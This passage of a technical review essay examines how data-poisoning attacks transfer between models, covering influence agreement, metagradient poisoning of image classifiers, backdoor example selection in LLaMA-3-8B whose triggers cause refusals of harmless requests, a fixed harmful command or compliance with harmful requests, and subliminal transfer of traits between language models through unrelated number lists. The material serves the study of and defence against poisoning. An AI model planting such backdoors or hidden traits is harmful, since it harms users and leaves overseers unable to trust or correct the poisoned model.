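$$r_{AB}=\frac{\sum_i\big(f_A(D_i)-\bar f_A\big)\big(f_B(D_i)-\bar f_B\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\big(f_A(D_i)-\bar f_A\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\big(f_B(D_i)-\bar f_B\big)^2}},$$

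where the bars stand for averages. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each entry is the change, in percentage points, in the probability that a model gives one photograph of a dog its correct label.

| Change to the training set (invented) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 500 pictures of dogs | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Remove blurred pictures | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Remove 500 pictures of ships | 0 | +1 | +4 |
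| Remove 500 pictures of dogs | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Relabel 100 dogs as cats | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.93 between A and B and 0.06 between A and C. An attacker who has A and wants the photograph misclassified would relabel the dogs, which lowers B's probability by two points and doesn't change C's. B's probability usually changes about half as much as A's, but the correlation, like the cosine in the earlier formulas, doesn't account for how sensitive the victim is.

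The resemblance to the cosine is more than an analogy. Suppose the only change is that one training point moves by a small amount $\delta$. Each model's loss then changes by about $p^\top\delta$, where $p$ is its poisoning gradient. If the moves are random, with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the agreement is

$$r_{AB}\approx\frac{p_A^\top\Sigma\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A^\top\Sigma\,p_A}\,\sqrt{p_B^\top\Sigma\,p_B}}.$$

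When the point is equally likely to move in any direction, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $r_{AB}$ is the cosine between the two poisoning gradients. So for small changes, agreement in influence is the same as gradient alignment. The two differ when the changes are large, or when some kinds of change are more common than others.

The second case matters a lot for attacks because two models can agree closely on the changes that people happen to try but not on a change that an attacker has searched for. The two least-squares models described earlier make the same prediction on every input but have poisoning gradients proportional to $(0.1,\,1)$ and $(1,\,0.1)$. Moves in random directions give an agreement of 0.20. If most moves instead shift both features together, so that moves along the diagonal $(1,1)$ are typically ten times as long as moves along $(1,-1)$, the agreement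 rises to 0.99, although neither model has changed. An attacker who follows the first model's poisoning gradient still does only a fifth of the possible damage to the second.

### Small and large language models

The most direct measurements come from work on choosing training data. The largest language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, are so expensive to train that developers first test data on small ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked when this is justified in *Small-to-Large Generalization*.

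Their large model had 760 million parameters, and the smallest had 40 million. Each trained on an amount of text suited to its size, so the smallest used about 370 times less computation than the large one. They trained a model of each size on ten training sets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers. Selection algorithms picked the other four, including one set of deliberately unhelpful texts. They then measured every model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they correlated the small models' losses with the large models' losses across the ten training sets.

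The losses mostly rose and fell together. Those of a model with 57 million parameters and 175 times less computation closely tracked those of the large model. (An appendix instead lists the small model with 80 million parameters and 85 times less computation.) Agreement generally improved as the models got closer in size. The smallest model agreed well with the large one on four of the six test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which consist of factual questions.

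A small model could show how data affect a large model's performance on a task even if the small model was useless at it. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag and COPA, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses correlated strongly with the large model's. Loss falls when a model shifts slightly toward the right answer, long before the model starts choosing it.

This is good evidence that size alone doesn't make models respond differently to data. But the evidence comes from only ten training sets, and they differ enormously. A model trained on technical documentation will do badly on general trivia whatever its size, and a few such cases can produce a high correlation. A poison, by contrast, typically changes a few percent of the data or less. Targeted poisons also depend on individual inputs, and at that level agreement was high for the great majority of HellaSwag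 examples but often weak for SQuAD questions.

### Removing images from a training set

On CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues also tested changes closer in size to a poison, using a narrow ResNet-18 and a wide one with about 64 times as many parameters. For each of four test images, they removed up to 10% of the training images, chosen at random, from those most or least similar to the test image, or from those with the most or least estimated influence on it. In other runs, they removed 25% to 75% of the test image's own class. After each removal, they trained eight networks of each width and averaged how strongly the networks preferred the correct answer. Plotted against each other, the averages for the two widths lay close to a straight line.

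That agreement is more relevant to poisoning, but both networks have the same design, so the test doesn't show whether a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 would respond alike. Averaging eight runs also removes much of the random variation in training, while an attacker's target is a single trained model. And the test removes images instead of altering them to mislead a model.

Retraining after every change is expensive, so researchers often estimate influence instead. TRAK, one such method, uses gradients from trained models to give each training example $i$ a weight $\tau_i$ for a given test example. To predict a model's output after training on a subset $D$, it adds up the weights of the examples in $D$:

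$$\hat f(D)=\sum_{i\in D}\tau_i.$$

Khaddaj and colleagues computed these weights on ResNets of many widths and used them to predict how the widest network's output would vary across random subsets. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.21 with weights computed on the widest network and 0.19 with weights from networks about a thousand times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell sharply only with weights from networks more than a thousand times smaller.

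The small network is therefore nearly as good as the large one for this purpose, but neither works very well. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the weak results to the estimation method and the randomness of training, and they warn that better estimates might depend more on model size. Two models can share all the influence that a crude method detects and still differ in the influence it misses.

They also tested an optimized change to the data. Choosing data to improve a model is the same problem as poisoning with the goal reversed, since in both cases one model is used to pick a change meant to affect another. They used small language models to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model. Text selected by any of the small models helped much more than random text, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model used only about a quarter of the large model's computation.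 In the comparison of ready-made training sets, agreement had stayed high even at 1/175 of the computation. The two figures measure different things, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if models agree less on optimized changes.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

The formula for the poisoning gradient of a linear classifier assumes that training has converged. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, avoided this by differentiating through every step of training. Write one step as $w_{t+1}=h_t(w_t,x')$, where $x'$ is the poison, and let training last $T$ steps. The derivative of the final loss is then

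$$\frac{dL}{dx'}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}\;\frac{\partial w_T}{\partial w_t}\;\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(w_{t-1},x')}{\partial x'}.$$

The last factor is how a small change in the poison changes the parameters at one training step. The middle factor is how the remaining steps alter that change, and the first is how the resulting change in the final parameters affects the loss.

For example, in the model that fits the average of ten numbers, with a step size of 0.1, moving the poison by one unit shifts the parameter by 0.01 at each step. Each later step shrinks the existing shift by a tenth. The total shift is 0.041 after five steps and approaches 0.1 after many, which is the value given by the formula for converged training. For a victim that stops after five steps, that formula would overstate the poison's effect by more than a factor of two.

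The calculation runs backward through training, so it needs the model's state at every step, and storing every state takes too much space. Engstrom and colleagues store a few states and rerun the training between them to recover the others when needed. This works only if the rerun matches the original training exactly, including the order of the examples and the random augmentations. With this method, they computed exact gradients through training for models with up to two billion parameters.

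An exact gradient can still be useless. For ordinary training routines, the gradients were often infinite and generally no help in improving the poison. The cause is that the trained model can depend on its data in a very jagged way. A tiny change to one image may send training along a different path, so the slope at one point tells the attacker little about what happens a short distance away. Optimization theory makes this precise. Let $f(z)$ be the final loss as a function of the poisoned data $z$, and suppose its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Then one step of size $1/\beta$ guarantees the attacker an increase:

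$$f\Big(z+\tfrac1\beta\nabla f(z)\Big)\;\ge\;f(z)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\|\nabla f(z)\|^2.$$

For a jagged function $\beta$ is enormous, so the guarantee covers only minute steps and minute gains.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training routines that respond smoothly to changes in their data. To score a routine, they ran it three times, on the original data, on slightly perturbed data, and on data with twice that perturbation. They checked whether each parameter moved in the same direction at both steps, giving more weight to parameters that moved further overall. Suppose one parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4 and another from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.6. The first kept its direction and moved 0.4 overall, while the second reversed and moved 0.1, so the score is $(0.4-0.1)/0.5=0.6$, where 1 would mean that every parameter kept its direction.

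Making the network wider, moving its normalization layers ahead of its activation functions, and scaling down its final output all raised the score, with little drop in accuracy. The score was also a good predictor of how far an attacker could raise the loss by following the gradients.

They then let the attack replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. The attack worked even though 97.5% of the training set was untouched, whereas Fowl and colleagues' poisons lost nearly all their effect once some of the data was clean. However, the attacker here could choose any valid image and also change its label.

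Gradient Cancelling, the best earlier attack of this kind, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same rules. The drop originally reported for it was larger, but those poisons did not have to be valid images. The attack first picks a set of bad parameters close to the good ones, then builds poisons that make the total parameter gradient nearly zero there. Training that reached those parameters would barely change them, but the method does nothing to lead training there. This probably explains much of the difference between the two attacks, since the newer one follows the path that training actually takes.

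An attacker can't make the victim use the smooth training setup, so Engstrom and colleagues also put the finished poisons into the training data of a standard version of the network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop in the smooth version. This is the paper's only transfer test, and it covers no other family of networks. The paper also doesn't tabulate results over several random seeds. However, the attack retrained from a new random start, with the data in a new order, each time it updated the poisons, so their effect can't depend on one particular start or data order.

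A smooth surrogate means different things in evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the surrogate's loss should change smoothly as the input changes. For this poisoning attack, the trained model should change smoothly as the training data change, because the attacker could not otherwise find a strong poison. The transfer result suggests that a smooth training routine and an ordinary one respond fairly similarly to the same poison. It doesn't show that smoothness improves transfer, because there was no comparable poison from a non-smooth surrogate.

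### A secret planted in language models

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses poisoning defensively, to help the owner of a collection of text find out whether somebody else trained a language model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and adds poisons that teach a model to connect the two, although the prompt followed by its response never appears in the data. The poisons are made with a text version of gradient matching. They made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the victim models started training from new random weights.

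They tried every pairing of surrogate and victim among models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the poisons transferred. Poisons from larger surrogates also worked better on smaller victims. For the smallest victim, they report the probability that a model not trained on the poisons would do as well by luck: $8.1\times10^{-4}$ with a surrogate of the same size, $2.5\times10^{-7}$ with the middle one and $3.4\times10^{-11}$ with the largest.

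The differences between these numbers are smaller than they look. Each experiment used four secrets with a one-token response, and a secret counted as learned if that token was among the model's ten most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, this happens by chance with probability $q=10/49{,}136$ for each secret. The chance of at least one success in four is about $4q=8.1\times10^{-4}$, of at least two about $6q^2=2.5\times10^{-7}$, and of at least three about $4q^3=3.4\times10^{-11}$. The three surrogates therefore led to one, two and three learned secrets out of four.

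Even a single success is strong evidence that the poison reached the victim, since chance would produce one in only about 1 in 1,200 experiments. The evidence for the ranking of the surrogates is much weaker, because the difference between three successes out of four and one out of four could easily be chance. The surrogates also differed in training as well as size. The smallest had trained on 100 billion tokens and the others on 20 billion, while this victim trained on only 5 billion. The smallest surrogate, which was the same size as the victim, may have done worst because it was so much further along in training.

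The result fits the finding that small and large language models respond alike to data. But all these models come from one family and share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues say that transfer to other tokenizers is not guaranteed. They also didn't measure how similarly the same data influences their models.

### Choosing examples for a language model

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, September 2026) tests more directly whether influence on one model predicts influence on another. It studies backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. An attacker adds a few examples to the data used to train the model further, so that a trigger phrase later produces a planted behavior. The three behaviors were refusing harmless requests, giving a fixed harmful command and agreeing to harmful requests. With the number of examples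 fixed, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples the attacker chose.

The obvious way to choose is to estimate each example's influence and take the highest-scoring ones. That assumes influences add up. But as Muhamed and colleagues point out, examples can also reinforce or duplicate each other, so the success rate of a set $S$ is in general

$$R(S)=r_0+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}b_{ij}+\cdots,$$

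where $r_0$ is the success rate without any poison and $a_i$ is what example $i$ adds on its own. The term $b_{ij}$ is positive if two examples reinforce each other and negative if they duplicate each other, and scores for single examples ignore it. For the refusal behavior, a set built up one example at a time, always adding whichever worked best, had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that were best on their own reached 49% together, and four copies of the very best one reached 0%.

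The scores for single examples weren't accurate either. Muhamed and colleagues compared the TRAK scores with the measured effect of adding each example alone, and for one behavior the highest-scoring examples tended to have some of the worst effects. When they selected from 50,000 candidates instead of 900 on a small model, the scores of the selected examples rose but the success rate fell from 36% to 16%. An estimate that is roughly right for typical examples can be badly wrong for the highest-scoring ones, which are the ones an attacker picks.

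Muhamed and colleagues got better results by judging whole sets rather than single examples. They trained the model on several hundred sets, measured the results, fitted a small text model to predict those results, and tested only the most promising new sets. With 1,500 test runs for each method, their average success rate was 77%, compared with 56% for the best single-example scores.

They then tried two kinds of transfer. In one, they trained the predictor on short training runs and used it to choose sets for longer runs of the same model with more clean data. In the other, they added sets chosen on LLaMA-3-8B to the training data of nine other models. In both cases they tested ten chosen sets, and the table compares the best of these with the best of ten random sets.

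| Planted behavior | TRAK score against measured effect (rank correlation) | Longer training, random sets | Longer training, chosen sets | Other models where chosen sets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 0.52 | 29% | 80% | 6 of 9 |
| Giving a command | 0.23 | 35% | 69% | 4 of 9 |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | −0.17 | 37% | 58% | 6 of 9 |

The predictor transferred well to longer training of the same model. Part of its advantage comes from the low-compute runs used to train it. With the same total computation, random search reached 58%, 49% and 48%, still lower than the predictor in every row.

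Across models, the chosen sets won 16 of 27 comparisons, while sets with no advantage would win about half. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that the properties of good sets "partially generalize across architectures". The count alone is weak support for that conclusion, although it ignores how large the wins were. On this evidence, two language models can respond differently to a few chosen examples, even if they respond alike to a switch from Wikipedia to books.

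Even one model's response is unstable. When the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the same poisons, the attack failed completely if every training step used all the data. If each step used a small random batch, success rates in some runs were as high as 71%.

### Does agreement explain transfer?

This idea risks being circular. If the changes used to measure agreement include the poison itself, saying that surrogate and victim agree is the same as saying that the poison transferred. The idea can account for every failure so far in this way. Pretrained victims, victims that learn without labels and victims with another architecture all responded differently from the surrogate, but so would any other victim to which the poison failed to transfer.

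Agreement between models can explain poisoning transfer only if their agreement on some changes to the data predicts whether other changes transfer. Nobody seems to have tested this across many pairs of models. Khaddaj and colleagues measured agreement but didn't run any attacks. Bouaziz and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues attacked several models without measuring how much the models agreed. Rosser and colleagues' Infusion comes close, because it uses estimated influence to build poisons that also work on other architectures. But we can't tell from a successful transfer how much the architectures agreed beforehand, or whether less agreement would have meant less transfer. The closest to a proper test is still the work of Demontis and colleagues, who found that the alignment of poisoning gradients predicted transfer only weakly in simple classifiers.

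The experiment wouldn't be very hard to run on images. One could remove random groups of CIFAR-10 images, retrain a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11 after each removal, and correlate their outputs on the benchmark's targets. Each architecture would need several runs per removal, because even two runs of the same architecture don't agree perfectly. If transfer depends on agreement in influence, the ResNet-18 should agree more with the MobileNetV2 than with the VGG11, since its poisons transferred better to the MobileNetV2. Testing more pairs of architectures would show whether the pattern holds. If the VGG11 agreed with the ResNet-18 as well as the MobileNetV2 did on random removals, but the poisons still transferred to it less well, ordinary influence would be the wrong thing to measure, and one would have to compare responses to the kind of change that attackers make.

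A good result would still not explain why two models respond alike, just as input-gradient alignment in evasion did not explain why the gradients aligned. In the language-model results, models of very different sizes responded alike to large changes in their data, so something other than size must account for most of the failures to transfer between architectures.

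## Traits passed between language models through unrelated data

Most of the victims so far began training from new random parameters, and many poisons worked on them anyway. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described an effect that seemed to depend on the starting parameters. The researchers gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls, and had it write data unrelated to owls. They then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on that data, and it became fond of owls too. In a poisoning attack, the teacher would be the surrogate and the student would be the victim, but the effect can also occur without anyone intending it.

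### Numbers that carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher gets a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune (train further) a copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and then ask this student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

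In the original experiments with OpenAI's models, student models mentioned owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues couldn't detect the trait in the data, either by asking another language model to judge the numbers or by putting the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Shuffling the numbers across replies sharply reduced the transfer, so a few unusually frequent numbers can't have been the whole signal. Transfer also failed between models initialized independently, which suggested that the student had to start from the teacher's parameters.

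### Learning digits from noise

A second experiment uses a small image classifier instead of a language model. The network has ten outputs for the classes of handwritten digits and a few auxiliary outputs that have no meaning. The teacher trains on labeled digits, using only the ten class outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random parameters and trains only to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.

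In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds and three auxiliary outputs. The students classified 55.28% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The worst student reached 26% and the best 76%.

### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Let $w_0$ be the parameters from which both models start, and let $f(x,w)$ be the outputs that the student will imitate, for an input $x$ and parameters $w$. The teacher takes one small training step $d$, which brings it to $w_0+d$. Let $J$ be the derivative of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $w_0$. The step then changes the teacher's outputs by approximately $Jd$:

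$$f(x,w_0+d)\approx f(x,w_0)+Jd.$$

The student tries to match these outputs by minimizing half the squared difference,

$$\tfrac12\,\|f(x,w)-f(x,w_0+d)\|^2.$$

At the shared start, the parameter gradient of this loss is $J^\top\big(f(x,w_0)-f(x,w_0+d)\big)\approx -J^\top Jd$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ goes the opposite way, so the student's step is

$$s\approx\eta\,J^\top Jd.$$

Its inner product with the teacher's step is

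$$d^\top s\approx\eta\,d^\top J^\top Jd=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the student's step never points against the teacher's. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's step left the imitated outputs unchanged. If the teacher took a gradient step on some trait loss $L$, so that $d=-\varepsilon\nabla L(w_0)$, then the student's step changes its own trait loss by about $-\tfrac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\|Jd\|^2$. Imitating the teacher therefore lowers the student's trait loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the imitated outputs may have nothing to do with the trait.

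For example, a model might have two parameters and a single output, with $d=(1,2)$ and $J=(3,-1)$. The teacher's output rises by $3-2=1$, and the student moves along $(3,-1)$. The student's second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the student's step with $d$ is still $3-2=1$. Another student that starts elsewhere might have an output whose derivative is $(1,-1)$. To raise its output it moves along $(1,-1)$, and the inner product with $d$ is $1-2=-1$. With different starts, the product of $J$ with itself becomes a product of two different derivatives, which can have either sign. If the architectures differ, the two sets of parameters don't correspond, and the inner product has no meaning.

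The argument compares the parameter gradients of two losses at one shared point, much as gradient matching does for targeted poisons, except that nobody has to optimize the data. It doesn't use an input gradient or a decision boundary. The input $x$ is only the place where the student compares its outputs with the teacher's, and random noise will do. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, not a necessary one. It doesn't cover students that start from a different point, so only experiments can show whether transfer to them fails.

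### From one step to many

Real teachers and students train for thousands of steps, and their parameters differ after the first. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the cosine between the student's imitation gradient and the gradient of the digit-classification loss throughout training. It was positive on 78% of steps and averaged 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 parameters, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, roughly a quarter of the measured average.

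To test whether such a slight alignment matters, they removed it by subtracting the part of the student's gradient along the digit gradient whenever the cosine was positive. The student learned to imitate the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, which is chance level. In this experiment, the alignment of parameter gradients clearly causes the transfer.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, follow the effect from the parameters to the student's predictions. The class outputs and the auxiliary outputs are both linear functions of the same last hidden layer, with weight matrices $W_z$ and $W_h$. If the teacher takes one step on a digit and the student one step on a noise image, the student's class scores for that digit change by a positive multiple of

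$$MM^\top(-\nabla_z\ell),\qquad M=W_z\,K\,W_h^\top,$$

where $-\nabla_z\ell$ is the direction in which the class scores should move to lower the loss, and $K$ measures how strongly training on the noise image affects the hidden layer's response to the digit. The product $MM^\top$ has the same form as $J^\top J$, so the change never opposes the right direction. Its rank is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, so three outputs can pass on corrections in at most three directions at a time. Over many steps the exact symmetry breaks, because the two models' derivatives are no longer the same, although part of it survives.

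The theorem gives the sign of the inner product but not how much of the trait the student acquires. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) proposes measuring this by the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's total weight change in training. In the digit experiment, this cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's later accuracy. Alignment of poisoning gradients predicted transfer much less well in simple classifiers. The measures differ, but alignment seems to be a good predictor when it compares the right gradients of two models that start from the same weights.

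### Is it an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of the language-model experiments don't change all of the student's parameters. They use LoRA, which keeps each large weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction to it,

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $\alpha$ scales it. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank grew. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, the effect disappeared, and in June 2026 they concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

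In the same month, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reported that full fine-tuning failed to pass on the trait, this time in three models. Training with plain SGD failed too, even when it fitted the numbers about as well as Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps.

Feng (2026) answered in July with *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*. Feng got the same rise and fall when using the same model and learning rate as Nief and colleagues. When Feng tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the low ranks worked too, because they need larger steps. The highest rank and full fine-tuning still failed on 10,000 number lists, whatever the learning rate. Both succeeded with more data, although full fine-tuning needed up to a million lists to approach the others.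 Training for 40 epochs on the same 10,000 lists helped less than training for two epochs on 25,800 different lists, so the students needed more varied data, not just more steps.

In one of Feng's runs, the student's sampled answers hardly ever mentioned cats for the first thousand steps, even though the probability it gave to "cat" rose smoothly from the start. The usual sampling settings never pick very unlikely words, so a student may have learned a little of a trait even if its sampled answers never show it.

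*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning and plain SGD together in a small model, Pythia-160M. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Blank and colleagues had tried and failed to reproduce an earlier success with SGD, so it is still uncertain how easily SGD produces transfer in larger models.

This part of the dispute was mostly about training settings. Nief and colleagues' curve holds for one learning rate and 10,000 examples, but it doesn't support their paper's title. Nobody has yet explained why higher ranks need more data. Feng used a different kind of data, preference pairs selected by a model, and found the reverse, that transfer increased with rank.

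Their other finding, which doesn't depend on the rank, is that a student expressed its new preference mainly under the system prompt it had trained with. After fine-tuning with the Qwen model's default prompt, a student named wolves up to 50.4% of the time under that prompt but about 13% with no prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. For a student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, the rate was 97.9% under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's. A poison of this kind could therefore be highly effective under the training prompt but have almost no effect in a product that uses a different one.

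### Teachers and students that start differently

In August, Hadley and Gultepe argued that a shared initialization is required. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma and Llama, then used each noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Since noise should weaken any meaningful connection between cats and numbers, they infer that the trait passes through accidental structure in the weights. Two models would share that structure only if they had the same initialization.

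As they state themselves, the inference holds only if the relevant structure doesn't arise on its own when models train on similar data. Their noise experiment can't test this because its teacher and student always had the same weights.

Tang and colleagues tested this with models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which let them change the initialization, the order of the training data, the collection of texts, the size and the architecture. They discovered that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights did not, and trained two new ones. Teachers wrote number lists as before, and control students trained on lists from a model without the preference. The table shows the share of students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median gain among these successful students.

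| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different texts | 37% | 2.1 |
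| OLMo, different initialization, same texts | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is far above chance. For the Pythia models that differ in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely give more than 586. Transfer therefore does not always require shared initialization. The requirement was a reasonable guess from the earlier failures, because transfer between different models is usually weak, and a gain of one or two points would be easy to miss in a handful of runs scored by sampled answers.

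The medians leave out the many students that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. These are small models not trained as chat assistants, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. In OLMo, where the training did little damage, sharing the texts helped slightly more than sharing the initialization, whereas in Pythia the initialization mattered more than the data order.

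Some of the signal was also simpler than in the earlier experiments. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within one model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In the larger chat models that Cloud and colleagues used, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. Small base models may pass on a preference partly through number frequencies, which another model could learn more easily than a subtle pattern in the sequence. This could explain some of the difference between the studies, but nobody has tested it across different models.

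Tang and colleagues saved Pythia models at 13 points of their original training and tried every saved version as teacher and as student. The product of one number for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close together the two versions were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. Within one model's training, most of the variation therefore comes from how well each version teaches and how readily it learns rather than how well a particular pair matches, so alignment alone can't explain most of it.

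The researchers also found transfer when the student imitated the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of training on its written replies. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is weaker evidence about unrelated data, because the probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one once the researchers removed animal names from the loss.

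### The network's body and its vocabulary

Madl argues that the answer depends on where in the network the signal is. A language model's last layer holds one row of numbers for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and scores a token by the dot product of its row with the hidden state. There are many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the rows can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the row for "owl" is $(1,0)$ and the row for "087" is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Adding $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to the hidden state to raise the score of "087" by 1 also raises the score of "owl" by 0.6.

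Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* gives evidence that such entanglement matters. Telling a Qwen model in its system prompt that it loves a particular number made it more likely to prefer the animal entangled with that number. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning. But Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that students acquired the trait even without entangled numbers in the data. They traced most of the signal to a small share of positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

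Madl's own experiments left the target word out of the imitation loss. The student's probability for that word still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of words with similar rows in the last layer. Making the target's row perpendicular to those of its neighbors stopped the transfer, while random changes of the same size did not. Models trained separately learn similar relations between words, so this kind of transfer doesn't require a shared initialization. In contrast, a tendency to agree with the user's false claims passed mainly through the layers before the last one.

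This would reconcile the theorem with much of what Tang and colleagues found. The digit experiment has a signal in the network's body and random auxiliary outputs, so its result depends on the starting parameters. Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers and learn similar vocabularies. But Tang and colleagues didn't check where their signal was located, and Madl's students imitated the teacher with particular words masked, which differs considerably from training on lists of numbers.

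In the digit experiment, the only part of the initialization that teacher and student have to share is the output layer. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, gave the student new random hidden layers, and it still learned to classify digits if there were enough auxiliary outputs. A convolutional student also learned. If the output layer has at least as many auxiliary outputs as there are hidden units feeding it, a student that matches all the outputs will generally have to match the teacher's hidden units too, and the class outputs can then identify the digit from them. When the class outputs had new random weights, students stayed at chance.

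Students much narrower or much wider than the teacher also did badly, the wide ones because they overfitted the noise, so students of intermediate capacity did best.

A disagreement about what the student learns is harder to resolve. Blank and colleagues say that it learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. They found that fine-tuning moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the system prompt had moved the teacher's. Hadley and Gultepe saw this only when they had created the teacher's preference with a steering vector, not when they had used a system prompt. But Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift that the system prompt itself causes, while Hadley and Gultepe compared it with a vector from prompts like "Tell me about cats". A student could match the first without matching the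 second, so the results may not conflict. They also come from partly different models.

### Ordinary text that a model selects

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe a mechanism that should work across models. Their teacher writes nothing. It only selects examples from an existing data set. They start from the hypothesis that a model's log-probability for a reply $r$ to a prompt $p$, under a system prompt $s$, is approximately a product of two vectors,

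$$\log\Pr[r\mid p,s]\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle,$$

with around 10,000 dimensions. The first vector depends only on the system prompt and the second only on the example. The effect of a system prompt such as "You love owls" is then a direction $v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and

$$\log\Pr[r\mid p,s]-\log\Pr[r\mid p]\approx\langle v,\psi(p,r)\rangle.$$

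The attacker can easily compute the left-hand side, which measures how far an example points toward owls, even if its text has nothing to do with owls. The method applies this measure to pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. It keeps the pairs for which the system prompt most increases the teacher's preference for the reply people preferred.

Each selected example may point only slightly in the right direction, but the effect adds up over many examples. Suppose that 10,000 examples are vectors of length 1, each with a component of 0.01 along $v$ and otherwise random. In 10,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about that size anyway, so no single example looks unusual. But the components along $v$ add up to 100, while the random parts largely cancel and leave a vector of length about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. The sum therefore has a cosine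 of about 0.71 with $v$.

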